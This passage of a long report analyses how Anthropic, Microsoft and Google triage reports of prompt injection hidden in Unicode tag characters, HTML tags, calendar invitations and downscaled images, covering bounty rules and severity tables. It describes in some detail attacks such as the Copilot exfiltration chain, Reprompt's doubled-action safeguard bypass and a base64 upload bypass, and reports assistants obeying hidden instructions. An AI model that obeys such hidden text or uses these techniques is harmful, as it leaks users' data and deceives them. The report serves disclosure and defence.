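The first two columns of percentages combine both encodings, and the last two combine runs with and without the tool. All four average over the hint levels, which hides most of the variation. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With the tool and decoding instructions, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%, because the model could write a short program to decode the message.

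The low rates without hints cast some doubt on the claim that models read tags as instructions unprompted. Rehberger often got better results, but he usually put a short visible phrase before the hidden text telling the model to act on it. He also chose demonstrations that worked, and some used Gemini, which Graves did not test. Graves paired the hidden instruction with a plain question that the model could easily answer instead.

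GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters, even with the tool and full decoding rules. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizer may merge these characters. Rehberger's statement that OpenAI removes them is a simpler explanation, since the model would then have nothing to decode. With the tool and a hint, the same model followed zero-width text 69% to 70% of the time, so a tag filter appears to block tags almost perfectly but not zero-width characters.

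Removing tag characters is therefore an incomplete defence, but it helps more than the highest percentages suggest. Those percentages depend on decoding instructions in the system prompt, which the sender of an email cannot edit. The sender could put a visible hint in the email, but a reader might notice it, and Graves did not test whether a model would act on a hint placed there. Someone who writes a skill has an advantage over the sender, because an agent loads the skill's name and description alongside its system instructions. Removing tags probably blocks the easiest way to hide instructions in ordinary email and web pages, but agents that run code and install other people's skills need further protection.

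Graves's comparison of polite and aggressive hidden messages is less convincing, because every aggressive message came with complete decoding rules, while the polite messages were also tested with partial hints or none. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the aggressive messages more often, 59.6% against 43.7%. Graves suggests that forceful wording may trigger instruction-following, but the extra help could account for the whole difference. Claude Opus 4 followed the aggressive messages less often despite that help, 23.9% against 32.0%, which is better evidence that training against such wording has some effect.

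Graves gave Anthropic and OpenAI preliminary results before publishing. Both companies have since released newer models, so the rates are more useful for understanding how the attack works than for estimating the current risk.

### Claudy Day

Anthropic responded differently to another report of hidden text that same month. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at Oasis Security found in Anthropic's websites and combined into one attack. A link to claude.ai can open a new chat with a question already typed in. The researchers found that certain HTML tags in such a link did not appear in the text box, but Claude still processed them when the user pressed Enter. (HTML tags are web page markup, unrelated to Unicode tag characters.) Instructions hidden this way could make Claude search the user's past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's Anthropic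 account. Another flaw, on claude.com, let the attacker place a Google advertisement that displayed a genuine Anthropic address but led to the malicious link.

Oasis reported all three flaws through Anthropic's disclosure programme. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw by the time Oasis published on 18 March 2026, but was still working on the other two.

Anthropic fixed data leaks that Rehberger reported both before and after it declined to act on tag characters, which counts against the idea that its attitude to hidden text had changed since 2024. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a 2023 repair of a flaw that leaked data through the web addresses of images. In December 2024 Rehberger thanked Anthropic for fixing a similar leak in its iPhone app, in a message that Simon Willison reposted on his blog (Willison, 2024). Microsoft also repaired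 a 2024 data-theft chain in Copilot that used hidden tags (Rehberger, 2024, *Trust No AI*).

Data theft therefore helps explain why Anthropic accepted the Oasis report, but not why it fixed the hidden text first. Another company, PromptArmor, had already shown that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, could leak files through the same upload route. Willison wrote about that report on 14 January, two months before Claudy Day, and the route was still open in March. If data theft had determined the order of repairs, Anthropic would presumably have closed this route sooner.

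The hidden-text flaw was also an ordinary interface defect. Anthropic's page showed the user one message and submitted another, so engineers had a specific component to repair and a simple way to test the repair. This doesn't explain everything either, because the redirect flaw was just as conventional and stayed open longer. Most likely, the data theft got the report taken seriously and the interface defect gave engineers something specific to fix. Oasis Security considers each flaw concerning on its own, but nobody appears to have tested how Anthropic would have treated the hidden text without the theft.

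Text hidden with HTML and text hidden with Unicode tag characters differ little in principle. Tag characters pasted into a chat box also make the submitted message differ from the visible one. A vendor that fixes this mismatch for HTML but not for Unicode should explain why.

### Who should filter

The model maker, the developer of an application and the designer of its interface can each defend against hidden tags. AWS addresses its guidance mainly to developers. In its example, an email assistant summarises a message and obeys a hidden instruction to delete the whole inbox. Developers can run AWS's filter code or configure Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's screening service for language models, to reject text that contains tag characters. Rejection is cruder because it blocks the entire message, while the filter removes only the hidden part. AWS also deletes stray halves of tag characters, because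 many models can recombine them. It considers these measures fundamental to critical applications.

If developers are responsible for filtering tag characters, each of them has to know about the problem. Amazon's own coding assistant had no such filter until Rehberger reported the flaw. An application can also become vulnerable without any change to its code if a user selects a different model. Windsurf's own model could detect tag characters but could not interpret them as instructions, whereas Claude, which users could also select in Windsurf, followed instructions written in them.

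A filter at the model maker's API would protect every application, including those whose developers have never heard of tag characters. OpenAI's apparent success suggests that this is practical. The best objection is that some customers need the exact text, for example to build a scanner for hidden messages. The model maker could remove tag characters by default and let these customers turn the filter off. The same approach would not work for zero-width characters, which some legitimate text needs. Application developers are better placed to filter those, because an application that handles only English invoices can be much stricter than a general-purpose API.

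Interface designers matter most where a person has to approve something. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and users often see a tool's description before they allow it to run. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares eight attack methods that use tool descriptions and other text supplied by tools. Only the method that used tag characters escaped human review. The paper attributes this to fonts. It reports that no mainstream terminal, chat program or code editor has a visible shape for these characters, so a dialog does not show them unless its designer has specifically provided for it.

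Rehberger suggested that Windsurf make the characters visible, though he thought removing them was probably more practical. Showing them is useful in an approval dialog, because consent means little if users can't see the whole description. He also rates hidden text as less severe than letting an assistant run tools without asking, which seems right.

### Anthropic's rules and the four test reports

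Anthropic has separate channels for security flaws and for harmful output. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites good-faith researchers to report potential vulnerabilities in its systems, and the company directs these reports to a form on HackerOne. Its *Voluntary commitments* gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. Its *Public vulnerability reporting* adds a form for universal jailbreaks (techniques that work consistently across many harmful questions) that produce information about biological threats.

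Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks through one of its bounties, but only for those that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for especially dangerous content. Researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* refers technical vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection and misconfigured systems, to the disclosure policy. All its examples are conventional flaws, so a researcher with a hidden-text report has to guess where to send it.

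| Report | Where it would go | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-only | Security form | Probably no fix, as with the tag report, unless Anthropic's own page hides the text |
| Misleading-answer | Security form or safety mailbox | Unclear, because nobody loses data and there is no close precedent |
| Data-theft | Security form | Probably a fix, and a reward if Anthropic did not already know |
| Banned-content | Safety mailbox, or a jailbreak channel if it qualifies | A reward only if it defeats the classifiers and the researcher has joined the bounty |

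These results are inferences from past cases, and only the data-theft row rests on several cases. The condition about prior knowledge comes from a leak that Ayush Paul found in 2026. He built a website that got Claude to spell out a user's name and other private details by following a series of links. Willison reports that Anthropic closed the hole but paid nothing, saying it had already found the problem internally. An outsider cannot check such a claim, but a vendor could make it more credible by showing the finder a dated internal record.

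The legal position is less clear for tests of a model than for tests of a website. Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and moved new reports to its bug bounty. The old programme's entry lists HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard promise to protect good-faith security research, but the field for HackerOne's separate AI safe harbour is blank. The blank field gives no specific assurance to someone testing how Claude responds to hidden text, although it is not a refusal. Neither label establishes whether Anthropic could close the account the researcher used.

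Anthropic's bounty rules on publication are more favourable to researchers than many. In the rules published on HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. This matters for input-handling flaws because they often affect several vendors' models. However, researchers may not tell outsiders even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written confirmation. This could mean confirmation that the report has arrived or permission to publish, and the wait lasts until Anthropic replies, with no fixed end date.

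### Thirty days for other people's software

Anthropic has a separate coordinated disclosure policy, with fixed deadlines, for bugs it finds in other organisations' software using its models. The policy does not generally cover reports about Anthropic itself. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and other flaws after 45, both down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will withhold the full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their seven-day limit.

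Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were based on the assumption that people wrote fixes at human speed and two finders rarely discovered the same bug. AI now helps write fixes and makes rediscovery more likely. The shorter deadlines will put pressure on volunteer maintainers, so Anthropic says it will keep including a patch or other mitigation where possible, and agree with them on a manageable pace before sending a large batch of reports.

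The argument about rediscovery applies well to hidden tags. Goodside, Rehberger, FireTail and Graves all published work on them within about two years, and Rehberger found that claude.ai still had no protection against them in skills two years after the first reports. A vendor can also repair a hosted service faster than most software. However, Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for flaws in software that is hard to deploy and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. A model maker could fairly ask for similar flexibility when a repair means retraining a model, but not when it needs only a tag filter.

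## Microsoft Copilot: a published severity table that asks who is harmed

A researcher who reports a hidden-text flaw to Anthropic has to guess from past cases how the report will be handled. If she reports one to Microsoft, she can work out much of this beforehand from a table the company publishes. In *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft rates attacks on its AI products by what the attacker achieves and how much the victim has to do.

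Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants. The consumer version runs in browsers, in Windows and on phones, while Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's email and documents. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives vulnerability reports and uses its published severity table as a guideline when triaging them.

### How Microsoft rates attacks on input

Microsoft classes attacks on input as "inference manipulation", which means manipulating a model's response to a particular request without modifying the model. It divides these attacks into two types. Prompt injection is the ability to insert instructions that cause unintended output with a specific security impact. In Microsoft's example, text from an untrusted source contradicts the system prompt and the model wrongly gives the text priority. Input perturbation is the ability to alter otherwise valid input so that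 the model gets the answer wrong, for example by changing an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

An instruction written in tag characters belongs to the first type, and the zero-width spaces and look-alike letters that the Cambridge group used against translation models belong to the second. Microsoft rates the severity of both types in the same way.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
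|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Click once or more | Important |
| Only influence the output | Not relevant | No security rating; Microsoft treats it as a content issue |

The method of hiding the text doesn't affect the rating either. An email in plain letters and an email in tag characters are equally severe if both steal the same data. MSRC also considers how easy an attack is, so ratings can change. According to SoylentNews, it rated SearchLeak, a one-click data theft from 2026, as critical.

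Content issues have their own categories, including hate speech, self-harm and information about weapons. MSRC decides whether such a report is in scope for investigation but does not assign it a severity. To decide, it considers how detailed the model's response is and whether the information is available elsewhere.

Microsoft once took a broader view of what counts as a security problem. Its triage guide, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), described adversarial perturbation as a breach of the integrity of a model's input, even if the attacker gained no access to anything. One example was an attacker forcing harmless emails into the spam folder. Microsoft had therefore described this kind of flaw before the Cambridge researchers reported theirs in 2021, so its slow response is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity.

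When Microsoft introduced its AI severity table in 2023, it gave a higher severity to manipulated responses that reached other users or affected decisions about them. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that injecting part of a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. If only the attacker saw the result, the flaw was out of scope. The current table keeps the emphasis on other users but requires stolen data or a privileged action, so a false answer shown to someone else no longer receives a security rating.

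Microsoft also changed its position on system prompt extraction. In 2023 it listed extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how sensitive the prompt was. It now states that extraction is not a vulnerability.

### What the Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, offers between $100 and $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the completeness of the report. These are the awards for complete reports of four relevant types of flaw:

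| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL and command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays up to $20,000 for bugs in the same category as the parcel company's, but up to $8,000 for a prompt injection that exposes the same address. Code injection can give an attacker control of a server that holds many customers' data, which is some reason to pay more for it. But Microsoft has already rated both flaws critical before it looks up the award. The lower award may instead reflect how common prompt injections are, or how little skill some of them take to find.

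A researcher may be able to reduce the gap, because Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, and a prompt injection that steals data could plausibly also count as information disclosure. The moderate award for inference manipulation is odder, because no current severity row for that category gives a moderate rating.

An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID, which a tester can get by typing a command into Copilot. The ID partly solves the reproducibility problem, since engineers should be able to use it to look up the exact exchange. The flaw must still be reproducible on the latest version, and Microsoft doesn't specify how often an attempt must succeed.

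Microsoft normally pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, for system prompt leaks, or for content issues. It also excludes flaws that the security community already knows about and categories of flaw for which it is investigating broad mitigations. These last two exclusions could well apply to hidden text, because tag characters have been public knowledge since January 2024 and Microsoft could describe almost any work on prompt injection as a broad mitigation. A researcher with a new way to steal data should therefore present the theft as the finding and the hidden characters as one step in it.

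The bounty covers consumer Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot is not on the list of eligible products, although it often has access to more valuable data. A report on an unlisted product may still earn an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy.

### Flaws that lie between the model and the product

Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. This works if only OpenAI can fix the flaw, but flaws involving hidden text are harder to assign. If an email containing tag characters makes Copilot search the recipient's mailbox, OpenAI could change the model so that it doesn't interpret the characters as an instruction, and Microsoft could filter them out or make Copilot ask before searching. Any one of these changes might stop the attack, so each company has a reason to wait for the other, as the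 compiler and editor teams did with Trojan Source.

The researcher usually sees only the result, so she cannot tell whether a filter failed or never existed, and she may not know which model answered her. The referral also names only OpenAI, but HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that Microsoft turned on Anthropic's Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers on 7 January 2026.

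Other parts of the bounty rules include third-party components of the service but exclude third-party flaws that have no qualifying impact on Copilot. This suggests that Microsoft will consider a flaw that harms Copilot's users even if it began in someone else's model, and that an observation about the model alone should go to OpenAI. Microsoft does not say this explicitly, and it reserves the right to reject reports at its sole discretion.

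She could report the demonstrated theft to Microsoft and the underlying model behaviour to OpenAI, but she would then have two embargoes to manage. If OpenAI published first, its advisory might show attackers how to exploit a product that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

### The 2024 Copilot chain

Rehberger told Microsoft on 17 January 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, less than a week after Goodside made the trick public. MSRC closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the severity would not be low if the flaw were part of a longer attack, and received no response.

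On 10 February Rehberger reported the longer attack to Microsoft, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes. The victim asks Microsoft 365 Copilot about an email or shared document that contains the attacker's instructions. Copilot follows them and searches the victim's other messages without the victim's approval. It then converts what it finds into tag characters and adds them to a harmless-looking link. If the victim clicks the link, the browser sends the hidden data to the attacker's server. Rehberger demonstrated the attack by stealing sales figures and, later, login codes for Slack, a workplace messaging service.

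The instructions in the email could be visible. The tag characters mattered most for getting data out, because they hid the stolen data from the person about to send it. Microsoft had blocked an easier method the previous year, when Rehberger reported that its chatbot could leak data by loading an image, without a click.

Microsoft opened an internal case on 13 February. In April it asked for time until the end of May, and Rehberger agreed not to present the attack at a conference that month. In mid-May the engineers were still working on what Microsoft called a comprehensive fix. By 2 July, 143 days after the second report, his demonstration no longer worked. Microsoft reviewed a draft of his post and raised no concerns. He disclosed the attack in a talk on 24 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates the post to 26 August.

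Publication came 196 days after the full report, well over the 120 days that Zero Day Initiative considers normal for a patch. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop interpreting or displaying tag characters, stop displaying clickable links, and stop running searches automatically. Prompt injection still worked after Microsoft's changes, but he noticed that links no longer appeared. He never learned what else Microsoft had changed, and MSRC did not answer when he asked it to share the details so that other companies could learn from them.

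The closure of the first report looks worse when compared with Microsoft's rules for conventional software. If a Windows vulnerability becomes more serious in combination with behaviour Microsoft designed on purpose, Microsoft rates it at the higher severity class that the combination reaches. Copilot's links and automatic searches were features, so by the same reasoning Microsoft should have rated the hidden characters as severely as the theft they made possible.

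The closure can reasonably be defended. The Windows rule does not formally apply to Copilot, and in January Rehberger had not shown that the combination worked. If MSRC rated every oddity by the worst attack somebody might build with it, almost all of them would be severe. But he warned the team in his reply that a longer attack would change the severity, and asking him what he had in mind might have saved more than three weeks.

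Under the current table, the chain would probably rate as Important because the victim has to click. Microsoft later fixed other flaws that allowed data theft in Copilot, including the one behind EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that needed no click (Fortune, 2025). It also addressed CoSnitch, which researchers had reported in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

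### John Russell's four reports

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had less success. BleepingComputer reported on 6 January 2026 that he was publicly disputing Microsoft's decision to close four of his reports about Copilot. According to a summary by TecnetOne, a security company, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, evaded file upload restrictions, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

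The upload restriction attracted the most discussion. Copilot refuses certain file types, so Russell encoded a forbidden file in base64, a standard way of writing any file as text, and uploaded the result. Copilot could then rebuild and analyse the file during the session.

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) gives Microsoft's answer in Japanese translation. The company thanked the security community and said the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. It explained that a report can be out of scope because it crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information. Microsoft did not say which reason applied to which report. Presumably the system prompt was the low-privilege information, and the uploads and commands affected only Russell's own session.

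Microsoft has a good case on the system prompt. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, does not consider exposure of the prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger arises if developers put secrets in the prompt or rely on it to enforce access rules. Users can often infer the prompt's rules from the model's answers anyway. The command report is similarly weak as a security finding, because an isolated environment is meant to let code run without harming anything outside it. Russell's report would have been much stronger if his commands had escaped that environment or reached another customer's files.

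Microsoft applied a boundary test to Windows before it applied one to AI reports, so it did not invent the test to get rid of them. BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* describes the criteria for security boundaries, features and mitigations, which Microsoft published to explain which flaws would get a security patch and which would wait for the next version. Microsoft's classification for online services is comparable. It rates cross-site scripting, an attack that runs malicious code in a victim's browser through a trusted website, as low severity if victims have to enter the code themselves. The Copilot bounty pays nothing for low-severity flaws.

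Microsoft also needs to limit which reports it accepts. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) acknowledges a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input. If the ability to inject instructions counted as a vulnerability by itself, any assistant that reads email would have a permanent one, and MSRC would learn little from repeated reports of it.

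Russell's best argument is that Microsoft chose to forbid uploads of certain files, presumably for a reason, and the restriction did not work. Another researcher agreed with him that this was a vulnerability, while a third called it a plain failure to check input. Such a failure can be a conventional bug, and language models' confusion of instructions with data does not excuse it. Engineers should repair the restriction if it protects anyone, even if the flaw earns no bounty. Otherwise, Microsoft could say that it protects nobody and remove it.

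Russell also pointed out that Claude refused the inputs that Copilot accepted, so the behaviour could not be an unavoidable limitation of language models. This is evidence that Microsoft could do better, but it does not establish a vulnerability, because one product can be more cautious than another without either exposing anyone to harm. A few refusals are also weak evidence of a reliable defence, as Rehberger's changing results with Claude Code showed.

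### Whether harm to another user is the right test

The test works best when researchers can show a complete attack. In the same month as the Russell dispute, the security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack that could steal data from consumer Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that the victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link containing an instruction. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to perform each action twice. The attacker's server then supplied further instructions, even after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

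If Varonis had reported only the weak safeguard, which it could have tested using its own account, the report would have looked much like Russell's upload bypass, in which a control fails but nobody else is harmed. Rehberger's first report had the same problem. The test therefore encourages researchers to withhold small findings until they can combine them into something serious, while attackers can do the same. It also favours people with the time to build complete attacks.

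Microsoft could avoid this without paying for every fragment. It could record such a report as a known weakness, assign it no severity, and review it again when Copilot gains new powers or another report relies on the same weakness. Payment and urgency would still depend on the harm to other users.

A different objection is that the test defines harm too narrowly. In February 2026 Microsoft described how companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click opens the visitor's assistant with a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026). Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It called the affected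 assistants "compromised" and warned that they could give biased advice on health, finance and security.

Microsoft deployed defences against this attack even though nobody loses data in it. Microsoft might argue that the attack changes the assistant's stored memory, which could count as a privileged action on the victim's behalf, whereas a single misleading answer makes no lasting change. The distinction has some merit, but a person who acts on one false answer about a bank account may suffer more than a person whose assistant permanently prefers a certain brand of shoes.

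Vendors warn users that AI-generated content may be incorrect, and Rehberger regards this notice as their mitigation for this loss of integrity. The notice helps with accidental mistakes, which are usually scattered and sometimes obvious. It helps much less when an attacker chooses the mistake and makes it plausible.

Microsoft can also shift responsibility to something the user agreed to. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a flaw that let a file's name act as an instruction to a programming assistant. Tenable tried to report it to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but could not use the HackerOne portal that GitHub required. When GitHub Copilot Chat became open source, its security instructions directed reports to MSRC, where Tenable submitted the finding in August 2025. Microsoft concluded that the flaw was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a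 feature with which programmers mark a folder as safe, should deal with it. That answer is persuasive only if programmers understand that trusting a folder includes trusting its file names.

### Permission to test excluded flaws

Microsoft's Copilot bounty is subject to rules of engagement for testing and to a separate document, the Microsoft Bounty Legal Safe Harbor. The Copilot rules do not specify whether that safe harbour covers research into flaws the bounty excludes. This is the most important legal question in the programme for someone like Russell, whose reports fell outside the criteria.

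Microsoft describes the excluded issues as ones that typically do not earn an award, and says it is happy to review every submission. It directs researchers to select "AI derived harm" in the MSRC portal when they report content issues, and it welcomes reports about safety and harm to society in its severity classification. This suggests that "out of scope" limits payment but not permission to test. However, inviting reports does not guarantee that the testing behind them is permitted, and Microsoft could remove the doubt with one sentence in the Copilot rules.

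Researchers can reduce their risk by following the testing instructions. Microsoft asks them to create a personal account and, where possible, include "MSOBB" in its name to identify it as a research account. This should help staff tell testers from attackers, but the Copilot rules do not guarantee that a marked account will stay open. The bounty also covers Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, whose terms Microsoft cannot waive.

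### The four test reports under Microsoft's rules

The results below assume that the researcher tests consumer Copilot.

| Report | Microsoft's likely classification | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-only | No security rating | None |
| Misleading-answer | Content issue, if it fits a category | None |
| Data-theft | Critical without a click, Important with one | Up to $8,000 or $4,000, possibly more as information disclosure |
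| Banned-content | Content issue, in or out of scope depending on the answer | None |

The self-only report fails because a changed reply involves neither stolen data nor a privileged action. The bounty also excludes injections that affect only the attacker, but that exclusion does not strictly apply here. Someone who copies text from a web page may not know that a stranger hid an instruction in it, which makes that person a victim rather than the attacker.

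The misleading-answer report fits Microsoft's categories poorly. The closest content category, information integrity, covers false or misleading material intended to deceive or to manipulate public understanding, and a wrong meeting time in one person's calendar barely affects the public. MSRC could still accept the report, since Microsoft notes that its list is incomplete. In 2023 the researcher could have argued for a security rating because the false answer reached another user. Her best chance now is to show that the same invitation can make Copilot take an action, such as sending a reply, which would make it a different and more serious report.

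## Google Gemini: hidden text classed as social engineering

The misleading-answer test report closely resembles a real one that Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, sent to Google in September 2025. He reported that a stranger could make Google's assistant, Gemini, misdescribe a meeting by hiding tag characters in a calendar invitation. Google declined to act, replying that the attack could only result in social engineering, the security industry's term for tricking people into harming themselves or their employer.

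Google has accepted some reports of this kind. It accepted Rehberger's report about hidden tags as a valid bug in February 2024, and in April 2025 it paid the security company Tenable for reporting a different prompt injection in Gemini.

### The calendar invitation

Gemini can read a user's Google Calendar and answer questions about it. Markopoulos sent an invitation whose title appeared on screen as "Meeting.", but Gemini reported it as "Meeting. It is optional." His account, published under the name vict0ni, describes replacing the description, the link and the organiser's details in the same way. One test named Barack Obama as the organiser. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it reached the calendar.

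He also showed that hidden text could corrupt summaries. Cyber Security News describes a poisoned review that altered an AI-written summary. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that he could insert a link to a malicious site into Gemini's results. In his tests, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed the hidden text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it.

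Markopoulos reported the flaw on 18 September, and FireTail published after Google told him it would take no action. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) covered the refusal on 8 October. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* muddled the flaw by describing white text on a white background. That is closer to an attack on Gemini's email summaries that Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) had covered in July. The two need different fixes, since white text consists of ordinary letters and a tag filter would not remove it.

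FireTail sells software that logs what a company's AI tools receive and flags hidden characters, so FireTail benefits if customers think model makers will not protect them. But Google disputed the importance of the behaviour, not whether it happened.

In January 2026 FireTail published a follow-up, *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, about text hidden in an emoji with variation selectors. It lists Gemini and Grok as vulnerable and Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude as not vulnerable. This overstates Gemini's vulnerability, because Gemini detected the unusual characters but could not decode them until the tester put the decoding rule in the visible part of the prompt. An attacker would have to do the same. FireTail did not report whether tag characters still worked on Gemini, so the follow-up does not show whether Google has since changed its position.

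### Google's argument

BGR quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". The argument seems to need three premises, and Google leaves the last one unstated:

1. The attack harms nobody unless a person believes something false and acts on it.
2. Removing the hidden text would leave people just as exposed to deception.
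3. An attack that works only by deceiving people is not a security bug.

The claim that harm requires a deceived person is accurate for the demonstration, in which Markopoulos stole nothing and changed no settings. It is less convincing for what the attack could do in other cases. According to heise online's *Google*, a German news report on Google's AI reward programme, one example of a qualifying attack is a manipulated calendar entry that opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off. An attacker who can hide a false organiser in an invitation can also hide an instruction there. Whether Gemini carries it out depends on its tools and on which actions require the user's confirmation.

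Social engineering is also an odd description of what happens to the victim. A phishing email usually gives its target something to be suspicious of, such as a strange address or a misspelt link. Here the calendar shows an unremarkable event, and Gemini names a false organiser in answer to the user's question. The attacker has manipulated the assistant, which the user trusts. A careful user could open the event and notice that the details differ, but people ask an assistant so that they don't have to check the calendar themselves.

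Google's claim that a fix would not help is stronger, because someone who never opens the event would also miss a lie written in visible text. Researchers could easily test how much difference hiding the text makes by sending the same invitation with the text visible.

Even so, the recipient or a colleague can catch a visible lie. Deleting tag characters would not make anyone better at spotting lies, but it would remove one way of telling them. Google accepts this reasoning for email. In a version of its general reward rules from before the AI programme, it lists forged sender addresses in Gmail among the issues that typically earn nothing, but acknowledges the risk and describes work to make the spam filter deal with them. Google could likewise have declined to pay for the hidden-text report and deleted the characters anyway.

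In September, Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible tag characters, but in a different way from the attacks that made them known in prompt-injection research. The campaign therefore isn't evidence of attacks on Gemini, but it does show that criminals use these characters outside the laboratory, evidently because they find them useful for deceiving people.

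The unstated premise is the weakest, because Google pays for some attacks that work only by deceiving people. Eighteen days after Markopoulos's report, Google announced an AI reward programme with a category called phishing enablement. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the category covers web-page code that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning that the content came from a user. The attack must be convincing and persistent. Presumably Google pays for it because the page gives a stranger's words Google's authority. A false answer from Gemini does the same, but it would not qualify under this category because the attacker plants no web-page code.

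When Markopoulos wrote, Google could have treated the flaw as an abuse risk instead of a security bug, because it had a separate programme for such risks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define them as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. Under the rules, a security vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk usually needs protections against large-scale exploitation. An assistant that reads strangers' invitations fits the description of an abuse risk. Google's argument justifies paying a small reward or none, but not leaving the hidden characters in the input.

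### Two reports in which data left the account

Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes a flaw in a feature that tailored Gemini's answers to the user's past Google searches. A malicious website could make a visitor's browser start a Google search and then interrupt it before the results loaded. The search still entered the visitor's history. If it was worded as an instruction to Gemini, the model followed it in a later conversation, because it could not distinguish the user's searches from the website's.

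In Tenable's demonstration, the user later typed a greeting and Gemini replied with a link whose address contained information it had saved about that user. Clicking the link would send the information to the attacker. The same method could expose the user's location. This flaw was one of three in Gemini that Tenable publicised. Another involved instructions planted in the activity logs that Google's cloud assistant reads.

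Tenable reported the search flaw on 4 April 2025. Google classed it as an abuse risk the next day and awarded a bounty on 10 April, but the repair took much longer. Tenable repeatedly asked for updates, and Google twice asked it to delay publication. Tenable published its advisory on 25 July, 112 days after the report, by which time Google had withdrawn the vulnerable model.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a way to hide text in images. Many AI products shrink a large image before giving it to the model. One common method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each pixel of the smaller image from a block of 16 pixels in the original, giving some much more weight than others. By adjusting the heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of a picture, the researchers made written instructions appear only after the picture was shrunk, so the model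 received instructions that the user did not see.

Products shrink images in different ways, so the researchers first used test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to identify each product's method. The attack worked on Gemini's website and API, its command-line tool, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's product. In the command-line tool, which offered no preview of the smaller image, a picture made Gemini email the user's calendar data to an attacker.

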